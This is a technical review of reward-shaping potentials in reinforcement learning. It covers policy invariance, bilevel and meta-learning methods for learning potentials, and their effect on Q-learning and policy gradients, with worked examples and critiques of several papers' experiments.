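# Learning reward-shaping potentials by meta-learning and bilevel optimization

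## Reward shaping, potentials and the two-level problem

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds extra reward to the reward that defines the task, so that the agent learns faster. Engineers have used it on robots and on video games such as Doom and Dota 2, mostly choosing the extra reward by hand. Other methods compute the extra reward. Some learn it from many related tasks, some pass gradients through the agent's own learning to find out which extra reward would have helped, and some train a second agent to set it.

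Extra reward may change which behaviour earns the most, and the agent then learns something other than the task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of extra reward that provably cannot do this. Users of a learned method can rely on the proof only if the method keeps to that form.

### States, returns and values

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a next state s′ (possibly by chance, with probabilities that depend only on s and a) and collects a reward. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts at γᵗ of its size. The return is the discounted sum

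r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The task reward is the reward that defines the task, before anything is added to it, and the true return is its discounted sum.

V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes action a first, and follows π afterwards. An optimal policy attains the highest possible V in every state by always taking an action with the highest optimal Q. That choice depends only on how the actions rank, so adding 10 to the Q-value of every action in a state doesn't change which action is best. The 1999 theorem relies on this fact.

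Many learners adjust the policy directly. The policy depends on parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, and the learner moves θ in the direction that raises the expected return J. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, write that direction, the policy gradient, as

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · Q^π(s, a) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and E is the average over the states and actions that the policy produces, with later states discounted. The update weights each action by its Q-value, so actions with high values become more likely at the expense of actions with low ones. Reward enters the formula only through Q, so a learned shaping reward affects the policy updates by changing Q.

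Learning is slow when reward is sparse, meaning that almost every step pays nothing. In the version of cart-pole that Hu and colleagues use, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, the agent receives −1 when the pole falls and 0 at every other step. The single −1 gives no clue as to which of the earlier pushes was at fault. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Hu and colleagues add 0.1 whenever the push has the same sign as the pole's lean, a hint that arrives immediately instead of at the end of the episode. In general the agent trains on

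r + F(s, a, s′)

where r is the task reward and F is the shaping reward, while the designer still judges the agent by its true return.

### Extra reward that leaves the best policy alone

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered the danger in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, shows the same failure in a small example. In a short row of states with no discounting, each step has a reward of −1 and the last step, into the goal, has a reward of 100. If the agent also gets 3 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away from it, one step forward and one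 step back earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1. An agent that moves back and forth forever therefore collects more reward than it could by reaching the goal.

The cure is to charge for the way back what the agent received for the way out. Ng, Harada and Russell put this in general form. Assign to each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the shaping reward be

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with the same γ that the agent uses to discount. In Klassen's row the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, so that a step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3. The shuttle then costs 2 per round, exactly as it did before any shaping. The theorem covers every task: adding a shaping reward of this potential-based form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property that goes by the name of policy invariance.

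The proof is a cancellation. Follow the agent along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears twice, as γΦ(s₁) when the agent arrives and as −γΦ(s₁) when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. The same happens to s₂, with γ² in place of γ, and to every later state before the last. If the episode ends after T steps, the remaining terms are −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T). The second is zero if terminal states have zero potential. In a task that never ends, it tends to zero as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases the sum is −Φ(s₀).

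So the shaped return of any path is its true return minus the potential of the state in which it starts. Averaging over paths gives, for every policy π,

V^π shaped (s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

Q^π shaped (s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts a number from Q that depends on the state but not on the action, so it preserves the ranking of actions in each state and therefore the set of optimal policies. Klassen points out that, because the identities hold for every policy, a policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount on the shaped task as on the original, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

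The argument depends on the condition on terminal states. If an episode could end in states with different potentials, the leftover term would depend on where and when the agent finished, which its actions influence. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of shaping rewards that change during training, Bahrpeyma (2026) adds that a learned potential is not necessarily zero in terminal states, so the programmer has to set it to zero there.

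Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Among shaping rewards that depend on s, a and s′, only the potential-based form is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies of every possible task, apart from a positive rescaling of the whole reward or the addition of a constant. People often overstate this result, but as Bahrpeyma stresses, it does not mean that every useful shaping reward must come from a potential. A free-form shaper, which is not restricted to the potential-based form, may well preserve the optimal policies of a particular task, but this has to be checked case by case.

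For example, suppose state A leads only to state B. From B, the agent can either return to A or move to a goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Let the discount factor be γ = 0.9 and the potentials be Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(goal) = 0.

| Step | Task reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

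The direct route from A has a true return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With shaping, it earns 0.9 on the first step and 1 − 1 = 0 on the second, so the return is still 0.9. The two returns agree because Φ(A) is zero. One loop from A to B and back earns a discounted shaping reward of 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. Shaping does change the timing of rewards. The agent receives a reward for reaching B before it has ever found the goal, and loses it on the next step whichever way it goes.

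The agent's only real choice is at B. Without shaping, stepping to the goal is worth 1 and going back to A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, if the agent then takes the direct route. Shaping lowers both values by Φ(B) = 1, to 0 and −0.19, so stepping to the goal is still better by 0.19.

The loop from A earns zero only because Φ(A) is zero. A loop that starts at B earns −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19, and Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that cycles never produce shaping reward. The theorem does not depend on that claim. An agent that circles from B forever collects −0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = −1 in total, the same −Φ(B) it would collect by walking straight to the goal, so circling earns it no more shaping reward than any other behaviour.

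A potential may also change while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the cancellation still works for F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. A changing potential that is not evaluated at these times can lose the guarantee.

### Choosing the shaping reward by optimization

None of this determines which shaping reward to use. In Hu and colleagues' example, the game Doom, a designer must assign values to picking up an object, shooting, losing health and losing ammunition. The designer has no instructions for choosing these values and will probably try many versions before one works. The work grows with the number of tasks. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that must solve grid mazes of all layouts. The designer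 has to write either a new shaping reward for each maze or a general one, which is presumably harder to write.

The alternative is to hand the choice to an optimizer. Give the shaping reward adjustable parameters φ, and write J(π; r) for the expected return of policy π when the reward is r. The two-level (or bilevel) problem is then:

Outer level: choose φ to maximize J(π(φ); r).

Inner level: π(φ) is the policy π that maximizes J(π; r + F), where F depends on φ.

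The inner level is ordinary reinforcement learning on the shaped reward. The outer level adjusts the shaping reward so that the resulting policy scores well on the task reward alone. Hu and colleagues solve a special case. They take a designer's shaping reward f and learn only a weight z(s, a) for it, so that F = z(s, a) · f(s, a). The weight can be large where f helps, zero where it does not, and negative where it misleads.

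The problem is awkward because φ affects the outer score only through the policy it produces, so testing a shaping reward means, in principle, training an agent on it. Doing that from scratch for each candidate takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues instead alternate between improving the policy for a while with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the policy fixed. Updating the weights requires an estimate of how the policy would have changed under slightly different weights, and methods obtain this estimate in quite different ways.

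The outer score is usually the true return, but it does not have to be. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a validation score as a proxy for generalization performance, which is not available to optimize. A designer who picks such a score hopes that shaping will steer the agent away from the policy that merely does best in training, so policy invariance on the training task would be an obstacle.

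*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition under which the outer objective is well defined: the inner level has either a single optimal policy or several with the same outer score. For example, if F exactly cancelled the task reward, every policy would earn zero on the inner level and so be optimal there, but their true returns would range from the worst possible to the best. The outer level would then have no definite number to maximize. A rule that selects one of the tied policies makes the objective well defined, though a practical learner may not follow the rule.

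Potential-based shaping satisfies the condition automatically. The inner level then has exactly the same optimal policies as the task, and these all have the same true return. If the inner learner always reached the optimum, every potential would get the same outer-level score, however useful it was. One potential can score better than another only while the inner learner is still short of the optimum, as learners usually are in practice. A method that learns potentials therefore has to score them before training is finished or use a different objective.

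A learned shaper may therefore have two aims, to speed up learning and to leave the optimal policies unchanged, and achieving the second does not guarantee the first. A potential of zero everywhere leaves the optimal policies unchanged but does not speed up learning. A potential that rises with distance from the goal also preserves them, by the theorem, but it steers the agent the wrong way early in learning. Even a sensible potential may not help much. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in convergence speed over ordinary shaping. Bahrpeyma asks separately whether solutions to the shaped task still solve the original and whether the shaped task is easier to solve, and finds established answers to the first question but only limited, case-by-case theory for the second.

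Achieving the first aim does not guarantee the second either. An outer level that selects F for its measured effect on the agent may not produce a potential-based F unless it is designed to. Bahrpeyma classified 21 additive shaping methods whose extra reward changes during training, according to what drives the change and what their inventors could prove. None of the methods that tune the shaping reward against measured performance came with a proof that the optimal policies stay exactly the same. Bahrpeyma treats this gap as a feature of the hand-picked sample, since the two properties are formally compatible. For example, an outer level could adjust only Φ.

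## Learning a potential from many tasks or many training runs

An outer level that adjusts only Φ keeps the guarantee of the 1999 theorem, but it also needs a way to rank potentials. The usual standard is the optimal value function V*(s), the highest expected return any policy can achieve from state s. Ng, Harada and Russell noted that with Φ = V*, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is zero.

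### Why V* is the natural target

Set Φ = V*, take an action a in state s, and average the shaped reward over the possible next states s′:

E[r + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The equality holds because Q*(s, a), the optimal Q-value, is the expected reward of the step plus the discounted optimal value of the next state. V*(s) is the largest Q*-value in s, so the expected shaped reward is zero for an optimal action and negative for every other action.

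In the earlier example with states A and B, V*(A) = 0.9 and V*(B) = 1. With these values as potentials, the shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 for the step from A to B, 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for the step from B to the goal, and 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 for the step from B back to A. Similarly, in every cell of a long maze that gives a reward only at the exit, a wrong step immediately gets a negative shaped reward, whereas the task reward alone is zero for right and wrong steps until the agent reaches the exit.

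In 2019, Zou and colleagues turned this derivation into a theorem stating that shaping with V* is "optimal for credit assignment and learning efficiency". They argue that the agent can immediately discourage any action with a negative reward, without considering whether the action will lead to higher rewards later. This supports the claim about credit assignment, because the next reward is enough to identify the best action. The claim about learning efficiency doesn't follow, because the proof doesn't compare V* with any other potential.

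A less accurate potential can give a clearer signal than V*. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the goal and γ is 0.99. In a cell where V* is 0.5, shaping with V* gives a step towards the goal a reward of 0 and a step away 0.99 × 0.495 − 0.5, or about −0.01. Now suppose the potential is also 0.5 in this cell but shrinks by a factor of 0.95, instead of 0.99, with each step away from the goal. The step towards the goal then gets about 0.02 and the step away about −0.03. For a learner that considers only the next reward, the gap between the two actions is five times as wide. The Q-values of the two actions still differ by only 0.01, because no potential can change that difference.

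The one-step property also holds only on average. Suppose the best action in some state leads with equal chance to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, with γ = 0.9. Then V* of the first state is 0.45, and the action earns a shaped reward of either +0.45 or −0.45. A worse action that always leads to a state worth 0.4 earns −0.09. An agent that tries each action once will prefer the worse one half the time.

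Errors in a learned potential weaken the property further. If the estimate of V* is off by e(s) in each state, the expected shaped reward becomes

Q*(s, a) − V*(s) + γE[e(s′)] − e(s)

An error in the estimate for the current state affects all actions equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. Errors in the estimates for the next states differ between actions and can change it. In the example, if the estimate for A were above 1.11 instead of 0.9, the step back to A would look better than the step to the goal. By the theorem, the optimal policy would stay the same, but the agent would have to learn from later rewards that the step back to A is worse.

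The main difficulty is that finding V* is about as hard as solving the task, since an agent that has V* needs only to sample each action in a state to find the best one. Zou, Ren and colleagues address this objection in the version they published at AAAI in 2021, *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning*. There they claim in their theorem only that shaping with V* removes long-term dependencies, and they call V* "arguably optimal". They concede that knowing V* partly solves a task, though it does not yield a policy without a model of the environment. They add that their reasoning is not circular, because they use V* as a learning target on one set of tasks and shape rewards on another. The approach therefore depends on how well a network can predict the values of a new task from those of related tasks.

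### Carrying value estimates from task to task

Konidaris and Barto had an agent learn such a predictor in *Autonomous Shaping* (2005), a technical report that they followed with a conference paper in 2006. They describe each state both by an identifier, which may mean nothing in the next task, and by sensations that keep their meaning across tasks. For example, a robot that searches one building after another for a heat source can use its map position only in the current building, but its thermometer in all of them. After each task, the agent fits a function from sensations to the state values it learned. In a new task, this function gives a first value estimate for each state the agent discovers, or equivalently a potential. The sensations don't have to be sufficient for solving the task, since the 1999 theorem allows any function of the state as a potential.

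In their test, an agent manoeuvres a rod around obstacles until its tip touches a target. A sensor at the tip reads signals from five beacons, which fade with distance. The agent trained in small worlds of 10 × 10 or 15 × 15 units and was then tested in one of 40 × 40. In the first experiment, one beacon always sat on the target and the other four stood at random places. In the second, three beacons surrounded the target at the edges of the world. In both, a single training world significantly reduced the number of steps the agent needed to first find the target. The agent then took slightly longer to settle on a good route than one whose value table started at a well-chosen uniform level, possibly because it had to unlearn estimates that were too optimistic. Konidaris and Barto had supplied a sensor that measured closeness to the target, or something near it, and they expected choosing the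 sensations to be the hard part in general. They also warned that an unlucky set of training tasks could leave the agent worse off than no training. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) developed the idea into a framework for deciding when such transfer is useful.

Matthijs Snel and Shimon Whiteson studied what the shaping function should be and which features it should use. In *Multi-task evolutionary shaping without pre-specified representations* (2010), they dropped the earlier practice of fixing by hand one set of features for the shaping function and another for the value function. They then compared several candidate shaping functions in *Multi−Task Reinforcement Learning* (2011) and found that the most intuitive one was not always the best, a further reason to doubt that V* is the best potential in every setting. In *Learning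 Potential Functions and their Representations for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2014), they aimed to learn knowledge that stays the same across many tasks rather than compact solutions to particular ones.

Zou and colleagues object that these methods learn the values of each task separately and then fit one potential to all of them. This requires a value function for every task, and where the tasks' values differ, the fit averages them. For example, a corridor might have three cells and an exit at each end, only one of which gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values from left to right are 1, 0.9 and 0.81 if the left exit gives the reward, and the reverse if the right exit does. A potential that depends only on the agent's position and is fitted equally to both tasks would be 0.905, 0.9 and 0.905, which gives the agent almost no direction. A potential that also depends on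 which exit gives the reward could fit both tasks exactly. The alternative is to learn a potential that a little experience in the new task can correct.

### A potential that adapts to each task

Zou and colleagues take the second route. They build on Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML; Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine, 2017), which trains the initial weights w of a network so that the network performs well on a new task after one gradient step on that task. For each training task i, MAML computes adapted weights wᵢ = w − α∇Lᵢ(w), where Lᵢ is the loss on task i and α is a step size. It then updates w to lower the adapted loss Lᵢ(wᵢ), averaged over the tasks.

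The network has to yield V*, and ordinary Q-learning estimates only Q*. Zou and colleagues therefore use a dueling network, an existing design with two outputs, V(s) and A(s, a), combined as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − maxₐ′ A(s, a′)

Taking the maximum over actions on both sides gives V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a). Once Q converges to Q*, the V output equals V*, and the method can use it directly as the potential. The loss Lᵢ is the usual squared Q-learning error, (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))², on transitions from task i.

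Training in the 2019 version repeats four steps:

1. Sample a batch of tasks.
2. In each task, act with the shared network, occasionally at random, and store the transitions.
3. Take one gradient step on the task's Q-learning loss to obtain the adapted weights wᵢ.
4. Change w to reduce the squared difference between the Q-values under w and the Q-values under wᵢ, averaged over the tasks.

The gradient in the last step passes back through the adaptation in the third, as in MAML, but it reduces the distance between the shared network's values and the values after adaptation. Since wᵢ is only one step away from w, this distance is small whenever a single Q-learning step barely changes the values, whether or not they are already right for the task. In 2021 Zou and colleagues replaced the distance with the Q-learning loss of the adapted network, which gives plain MAML. This loss is low when one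 step makes the values accurate, so it better measures how well the network adapts.

Neither loss measures learning speed, and no agent learns from shaped reward during this training. The V output becomes a potential only afterwards. Zou and colleagues thus avoid the problem that all potentials get the same score once the inner learner has reached the optimum. But they assume that a potential close to V* will speed up learning, and they test this only in the experiments on new tasks.

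On a new task, the simpler option is to freeze the V output and use it to shape the rewards of a new agent. The agent can use any learning algorithm, and the new task can have different actions, because the potential depends only on the state. The 1999 theorem applies without modification once the programmer sets the potential of terminal states to zero.

If the new task has the same actions as the training tasks, the method can also adapt the potential while it learns. It starts from the trained weights and alternates two updates:

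Update of A: reduce (r + γV(s′) − V(s) + γ maxₐ′ A(s′, a′) − A(s, a))²

Update of V: move V(s) towards V(s) + maxₐ A(s, a)

The first update is Q-learning on the shaped reward, with A as the Q-value. If it ran to convergence, A(s, a) would equal Q*(s, a) − V(s), so its maximum over actions would be V*(s) − V(s), the remaining error of the potential. The second update adds this correction to V. Zou and colleagues alternate single steps of the two updates, because waiting for convergence would make adaptation slow.

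The potential is now changing, yet the agent keeps learning the original task. Regrouping the terms of the first update gives

(r + γ[V(s′) + maxₐ′ A(s′, a′)] − [V(s) + A(s, a)])²

This is the Q-learning error on the task reward alone, for Q-values equal to V + A. The potentials don't bias it, because every update recomputes the shaping reward with the current V, including for stored transitions. Replayed data and changing potentials cause more trouble in other designs. The same identity implies that the shaped reward adds no information about the task. Zou and colleagues compare the method with MAML's test procedure, plain Q-learning from the trained weights. When both start from the same weights, any advantage has to come from how the method combines and updates the two outputs.

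### Experiments on cart-poles, mazes and CoinRun

The cart-pole experiments vary the length of the pole between 0.25 and 5, which changes how it moves. The agent receives 1 for each step on which the pole stays within 15 degrees of vertical, up to 200 steps. The 2019 version trained the network for 500 rounds of 10 tasks each, with five random seeds, and tested it on 40 new pole lengths. With the adapting potential, the median agent reached the maximum return of 200 after 4 update steps. MAML's procedure, started from the same weights, needed 8. Each step of Zou and colleagues' algorithm updates A and V once each, so 4 steps involve 8 gradient updates, but the method needs less experience because it collects new data only once per step.

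With the potential frozen, they trained new agents from random weights. A standard deep Q-network reached 200 with shaping, but had not reached it without shaping by the end of the test. They then replaced the original two actions, pushing left or right with a fixed force, with a continuous range of forces. The new agent used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions that trains a separate policy network together with a Q-value network. Shaping again sped up learning considerably, whereas the returns of unshaped agents first fell below 25. This is the best evidence for the value of a potential that depends only on the state, since MAML cannot transfer a network between different sets of actions.

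In the maze tasks, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and none before it, and an episode ends after 50 steps. In 2019 Zou and colleagues trained on 800 empty maps of 10 × 10 cells, and separately on 4,000 maps of 8 × 8 cells in which each cell held an obstacle with probability 0.2. On new maps, agents with the learned potential improved faster than the baselines in both the frozen and the adapting mode. The potential network's input contains the whole map, with the goal as one layer, so a single network can assign different values to the same cell in different mazes. In cart-pole, by contrast, the four state variables do not include the pole's length, so a frozen potential has to average over poles of different lengths.

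The 2021 version adds comparisons with other potentials. Agents learned faster with the learned potential than with one based on distance to the goal, the usual choice for mazes. Manhattan and straight-line distance performed almost identically, and both did better than no shaping. By the theorem, a potential taken from an untrained network also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but with it the median return stayed at zero for as many updates as the main comparison ran.

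Zou and colleagues also plotted the learned potential over a new maze. It falls faster with distance from the goal than the discount factor of 0.99 implies, and cells at the same distance do not always have the same value. It still beat the hand-written potentials. As in the earlier calculation, a potential that is too steep can favor the right actions. The results therefore show that an approximation to V* is useful, but not that V* itself would be best.

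The largest test was CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels that the agent sees as images. The network trained on 2,000 levels and was tested on 1,000 others. It beat a single agent trained on all the levels together, even when that agent used the stronger learning algorithm Rainbow. Zou and colleagues use this agent as a stand-in for the older averaging methods. The network also beat PEARL and MQL, two other meta-learning methods. Combining it with either one worked better than that method alone, and the combination with MQL performed best overall. The learning curves on new tasks don't count the experience from the training tasks, so only the comparisons with other pre-trained methods are fair. Some of the competing methods caught up when Zou and colleagues gave them much more training. They expect their method to fail on a set of tasks as different as pushing, sliding and pressing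 with a robot hand.

### One potential for several environments

*HMRL* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2020) relaxes Zou and colleagues' requirement that all tasks share the same states. For example, two environments may show the agent the same hallway, one from its own viewpoint and one from above, so the images have little in common. HMRL maps both to a common description, the meta-state, and defines the potential on that. In the Hallway task, the meta-state is the coordinates of the agent and the target. In the Maze task, where the environments differ in size, a learned linear function converts the coordinates to positions on a small common map. Training alternates between the potential and the policy, which learns by MAML on the shaped reward.

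The ideal potential for a meta-state is the average of V* over all the tasks and states that correspond to it. Since V* is unknown, HMRL uses the returns of the current policies instead, which are lower than V* as long as the policies are imperfect. The published formula also sums the shaped reward instead of the task reward. Because shaping subtracts a state's potential from its return, fitting the potential to the shaped return drives it towards half of the average true return, apart from the term left over at the end of the episode. This error doesn't change the direction in which the potential increases, so a program that follows the formula would still guide the agent to the target, but with a weaker signal.

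The proof of policy invariance is incomplete because Hua and colleagues sum the shaping rewards as in the 1999 argument but drop the last term, the discounted potential of the final state. Their episodes stop after at most 80 steps in the Hallway and 150 in the Maze, even if the agent has not reached the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, the dropped term would still be 45% of the final state's potential after 80 steps and 22% after 150. Because this term varies with the policy, the proof needs either an explicit rule that sets the final potential to zero or a learner that treats the time limit as an interruption rather than the end of the task.

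In both tasks HMRL learned faster than MAML and two meta-learning methods designed for sparse rewards, NoRML and variBAD. It also did better than a version without the meta-state, in which the potential took the raw observations of all environments as input, as in Zou and colleagues' method. Hua and colleagues attribute the difference to noise from mixing dissimilar states. The comparison somewhat favours HMRL, because its designers chose the coordinates of the agent and target for the meta-state, and those are most of what someone would need to write a distance-based potential by hand.

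In a further test, Hua and colleagues moved the agent to a new hallway map and gave it new actions, turning by 30 degrees and moving forward or back. Before any update, the transferred potential peaked some distance from the target, and in the first-person environment the agent's paths bent towards that peak. The false peak disappeared after the potential and the policy trained on the new map. In the top-down environment, the agent did not drift even before the update.

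### Tuning a potential during a single training run

A more direct approach is to try potentials on a learning agent and keep the ones that work. *Automated Reward Shaping via Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Pressurizer Level Control* (Seoung and Lee, 2026) does this in a simulator of a nuclear power plant. The pressurizer is the vessel that regulates the pressure and water level of the reactor's coolant. The agent moves two valves to bring the level to 50%, starting from about 30% or about 70%. It receives a reward of 10 on each step within one percentage point of the target, minus a penalty for the squared distance from the target and a further penalty for falling below it.

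The potential is a function of the water level alone that joins five points with straight lines and has a fixed peak height of 1,000. Seven numbers define it: the positions of the five points and the heights of the two next to the peak. A small network, the outer policy, chooses these numbers using only the tracking error and the undershoot, averaged over the last 10 episodes. Seoung and Lee divide the resulting shaping reward by 100.

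Every 10 episodes the outer policy sets a new potential and then receives a score. The score is minus a weighted sum of the same two averages, with an extra penalty if the level leaves the safe range. The training rule moves the policy's output towards settings that scored better than expected. Seoung and Lee chose this rule because the usual policy gradient would be noisier with so few scores. The inner learner is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that also rewards some randomness in the policy. It is never reset, so each new potential is applied to an agent already trained under the earlier ones.

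This method comes closest to the two-level problem among those that fit a potential across tasks or episodes. Its outer score measures how well the agent performs, whereas Zou and colleagues and HMRL measure how accurate the values are. The outer policy can only move points of a potential, so every shaping reward it produces keeps the potential-based form. Outer-loop searches over rewards without that form lack its protection against changing the optimal policy.

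Seoung and Lee ran eight experiments of about 10,000 episodes each, one for each combination of two directions and four weightings of undershoot against tracking error. The figures are averages over the last 200 episodes, and lower is better.

| Weight on tracking : undershoot | Falling level: tracking error | Falling level: undershoot | Rising level: tracking error | Rising level: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
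| 1 : 0 | 303.5 | 1.414 | 50.7 | 4.056 |
| 1 : 10 | 266.8 | 0.011 | 67.6 | 3.655 |
| 1 : 20 | 293.2 | 0.517 | 88.4 | 2.904 |
| 1 : 30 | 270.9 | 0.188 | 94.1 | 1.432 |

Seoung and Lee conclude that the learned shaping consistently speeds up convergence. Their results table cannot support this, because every run in it uses shaping and it reports final performance, not speed. For a falling level, the best result came at 1 : 10 and the ratios on either side did worse, with no steady trend, as one might expect if single runs vary a good deal. For a rising level, the improvement at 1 : 30 comes partly from a change of metric, since that run measured overshoot and the other three measured undershoot.

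The potentials that the outer policy chose are also hard to interpret. Seoung and Lee note that the peak is never exactly at 50%. With a falling level and a weighting of 1 : 10 it is at 54.9%, which they read as a way of making the agent slow down in time. However, the peak is above 50% in only two of the four runs with a falling level and below it in the other two, and the four runs with a rising level split the same way. They explain the high plateaus at the largest undershoot weight as a way of making the shaping as strong as possible everywhere, but a plateau nearly removes the shaping. In the 1 : 30 run with a rising level, the potential climbs only from about 997 to about 999 as the water rises from 30% to 50%. After division by 100, the whole climb adds about 0.03 to the reward, apart from a nearly constant amount per step that comes from discounting, while each step at the target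 gives a reward of 10.

The differences in the table are also puzzling, since a converged learner on an unchanged task would do equally well under every potential. Runs with different weightings might still perform differently because SAC had not converged, because the potential kept changing, or by chance. The task reward also has its own weights for tracking error and undershoot, and if these varied with the setting, the runs were solving different tasks. An unshaped run for each setting, repeated with several random seeds, would separate the effect of the potential from other causes.

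## What a potential can and cannot change in learning

An outer level such as Seoung and Lee's can find a good potential only if different potentials make the agent learn differently. The 1999 theorem shows that a potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it doesn't cover how a learner reaches them. For the two simplest kinds of learner, the potential affects learning less than one might expect, because the cancellation that preserves the optimal policies also removes most of the shaping reward from the updates.

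### A potential as a starting point for Q-learning

Tabular Q-learning stores one number Q(s, a) for each state and action. After each step it corrects the entry for the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate and the bracketed term is the error of the old entry. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first appeared in 2003) compares two such learners. One starts from a table Q₀(s, a) and receives a shaping reward built from Φ, while the other starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. If both go through the same sequence of experiences, their tables change by the same amount at every step.

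The proof is by induction. Suppose that both tables have so far changed by the same amounts Δ(s, a). The shaped learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ [Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

The other learner has no shaping reward in its error, but its entries for s′ all include Φ(s′) and its entry for (s, a) includes Φ(s). Φ(s′) is the same for every action, so it can be taken out of the maximum, and the two learners' errors are equal. Both learners therefore make the same update, and their entries for any state s always differ by exactly Φ(s).

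Despite this difference, the two learners choose each action with the same probability if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state. This holds for greedy choice and for the two usual ways of exploring: ε-greedy, which acts at random with a small probability ε, and softmax, which favours actions with higher Q-values. The result also requires a fixed potential, equal learning rates and a separate table entry for each state and action. Wiewiora extends it to related algorithms such as Sarsa and recommends simply initializing the table with Φ for discrete tasks.

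*Equivalent* here means equivalent to a learner that starts from Φ. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) concludes that shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged, but the proposition in the same appendix includes the changed starting values. Starting values strongly affect exploration, so a shaped learner can be much faster or slower than an unshaped one that starts from zero. Wiewiora cites results for tasks in which the agent must reach a goal. If the Q-values start below their optimal values, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal, but if they start above them and the environment is deterministic, the time is polynomial. An agent with optimistic values keeps trying new actions because the actions it has already tried look worse than the untried ones.

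Even using V* as the potential does not remove this dependence. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, did so in a 25 × 25 grid and found that convergence speed still depended on the initial Q-values. The example with states A and B shows why. With Φ = V*, the shaped optimal values at B are 0 for the step to the goal and −0.19 for the step back to A. If both Q-values start at −0.1, the first step to the goal raises its Q-value towards 0, and a greedy agent prefers that step from then on. If both start at 0, the Q-value for the step to the goal stays at 0 and ties with that of the untried step back, so the agent has to try the wrong action to rule it out. Higher initial Q-values cause more such trials. By Wiewiora's result, adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state has the same effect as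 raising all the initial Q-values by that constant.

### The average policy gradient does not change

Policy-gradient methods have no table to initialize, but the potential cancels out of their updates too. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proved this for the simplest such method, REINFORCE. The agent completes an episode with its current policy. For each step t, the program computes Gₜ, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step onwards, and ψₜ = ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The update is

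ĝ = Σₜ ψₜ Gₜ

This is the policy gradient on average over episodes, except that Gupta and colleagues leave out the discount on later states, as most programs do.

With potential-based shaping and zero potential in terminal states, the shaping rewards from step t onwards add up to −Φ(sₜ), by the same cancellation as in the 1999 proof. The shaped update is therefore

ĝ − Σₜ ψₜ Φ(sₜ)

Once the agent is in a given state, Φ(sₜ) is a fixed number, and ψₜ averages to zero over the policy's choice of action:

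Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

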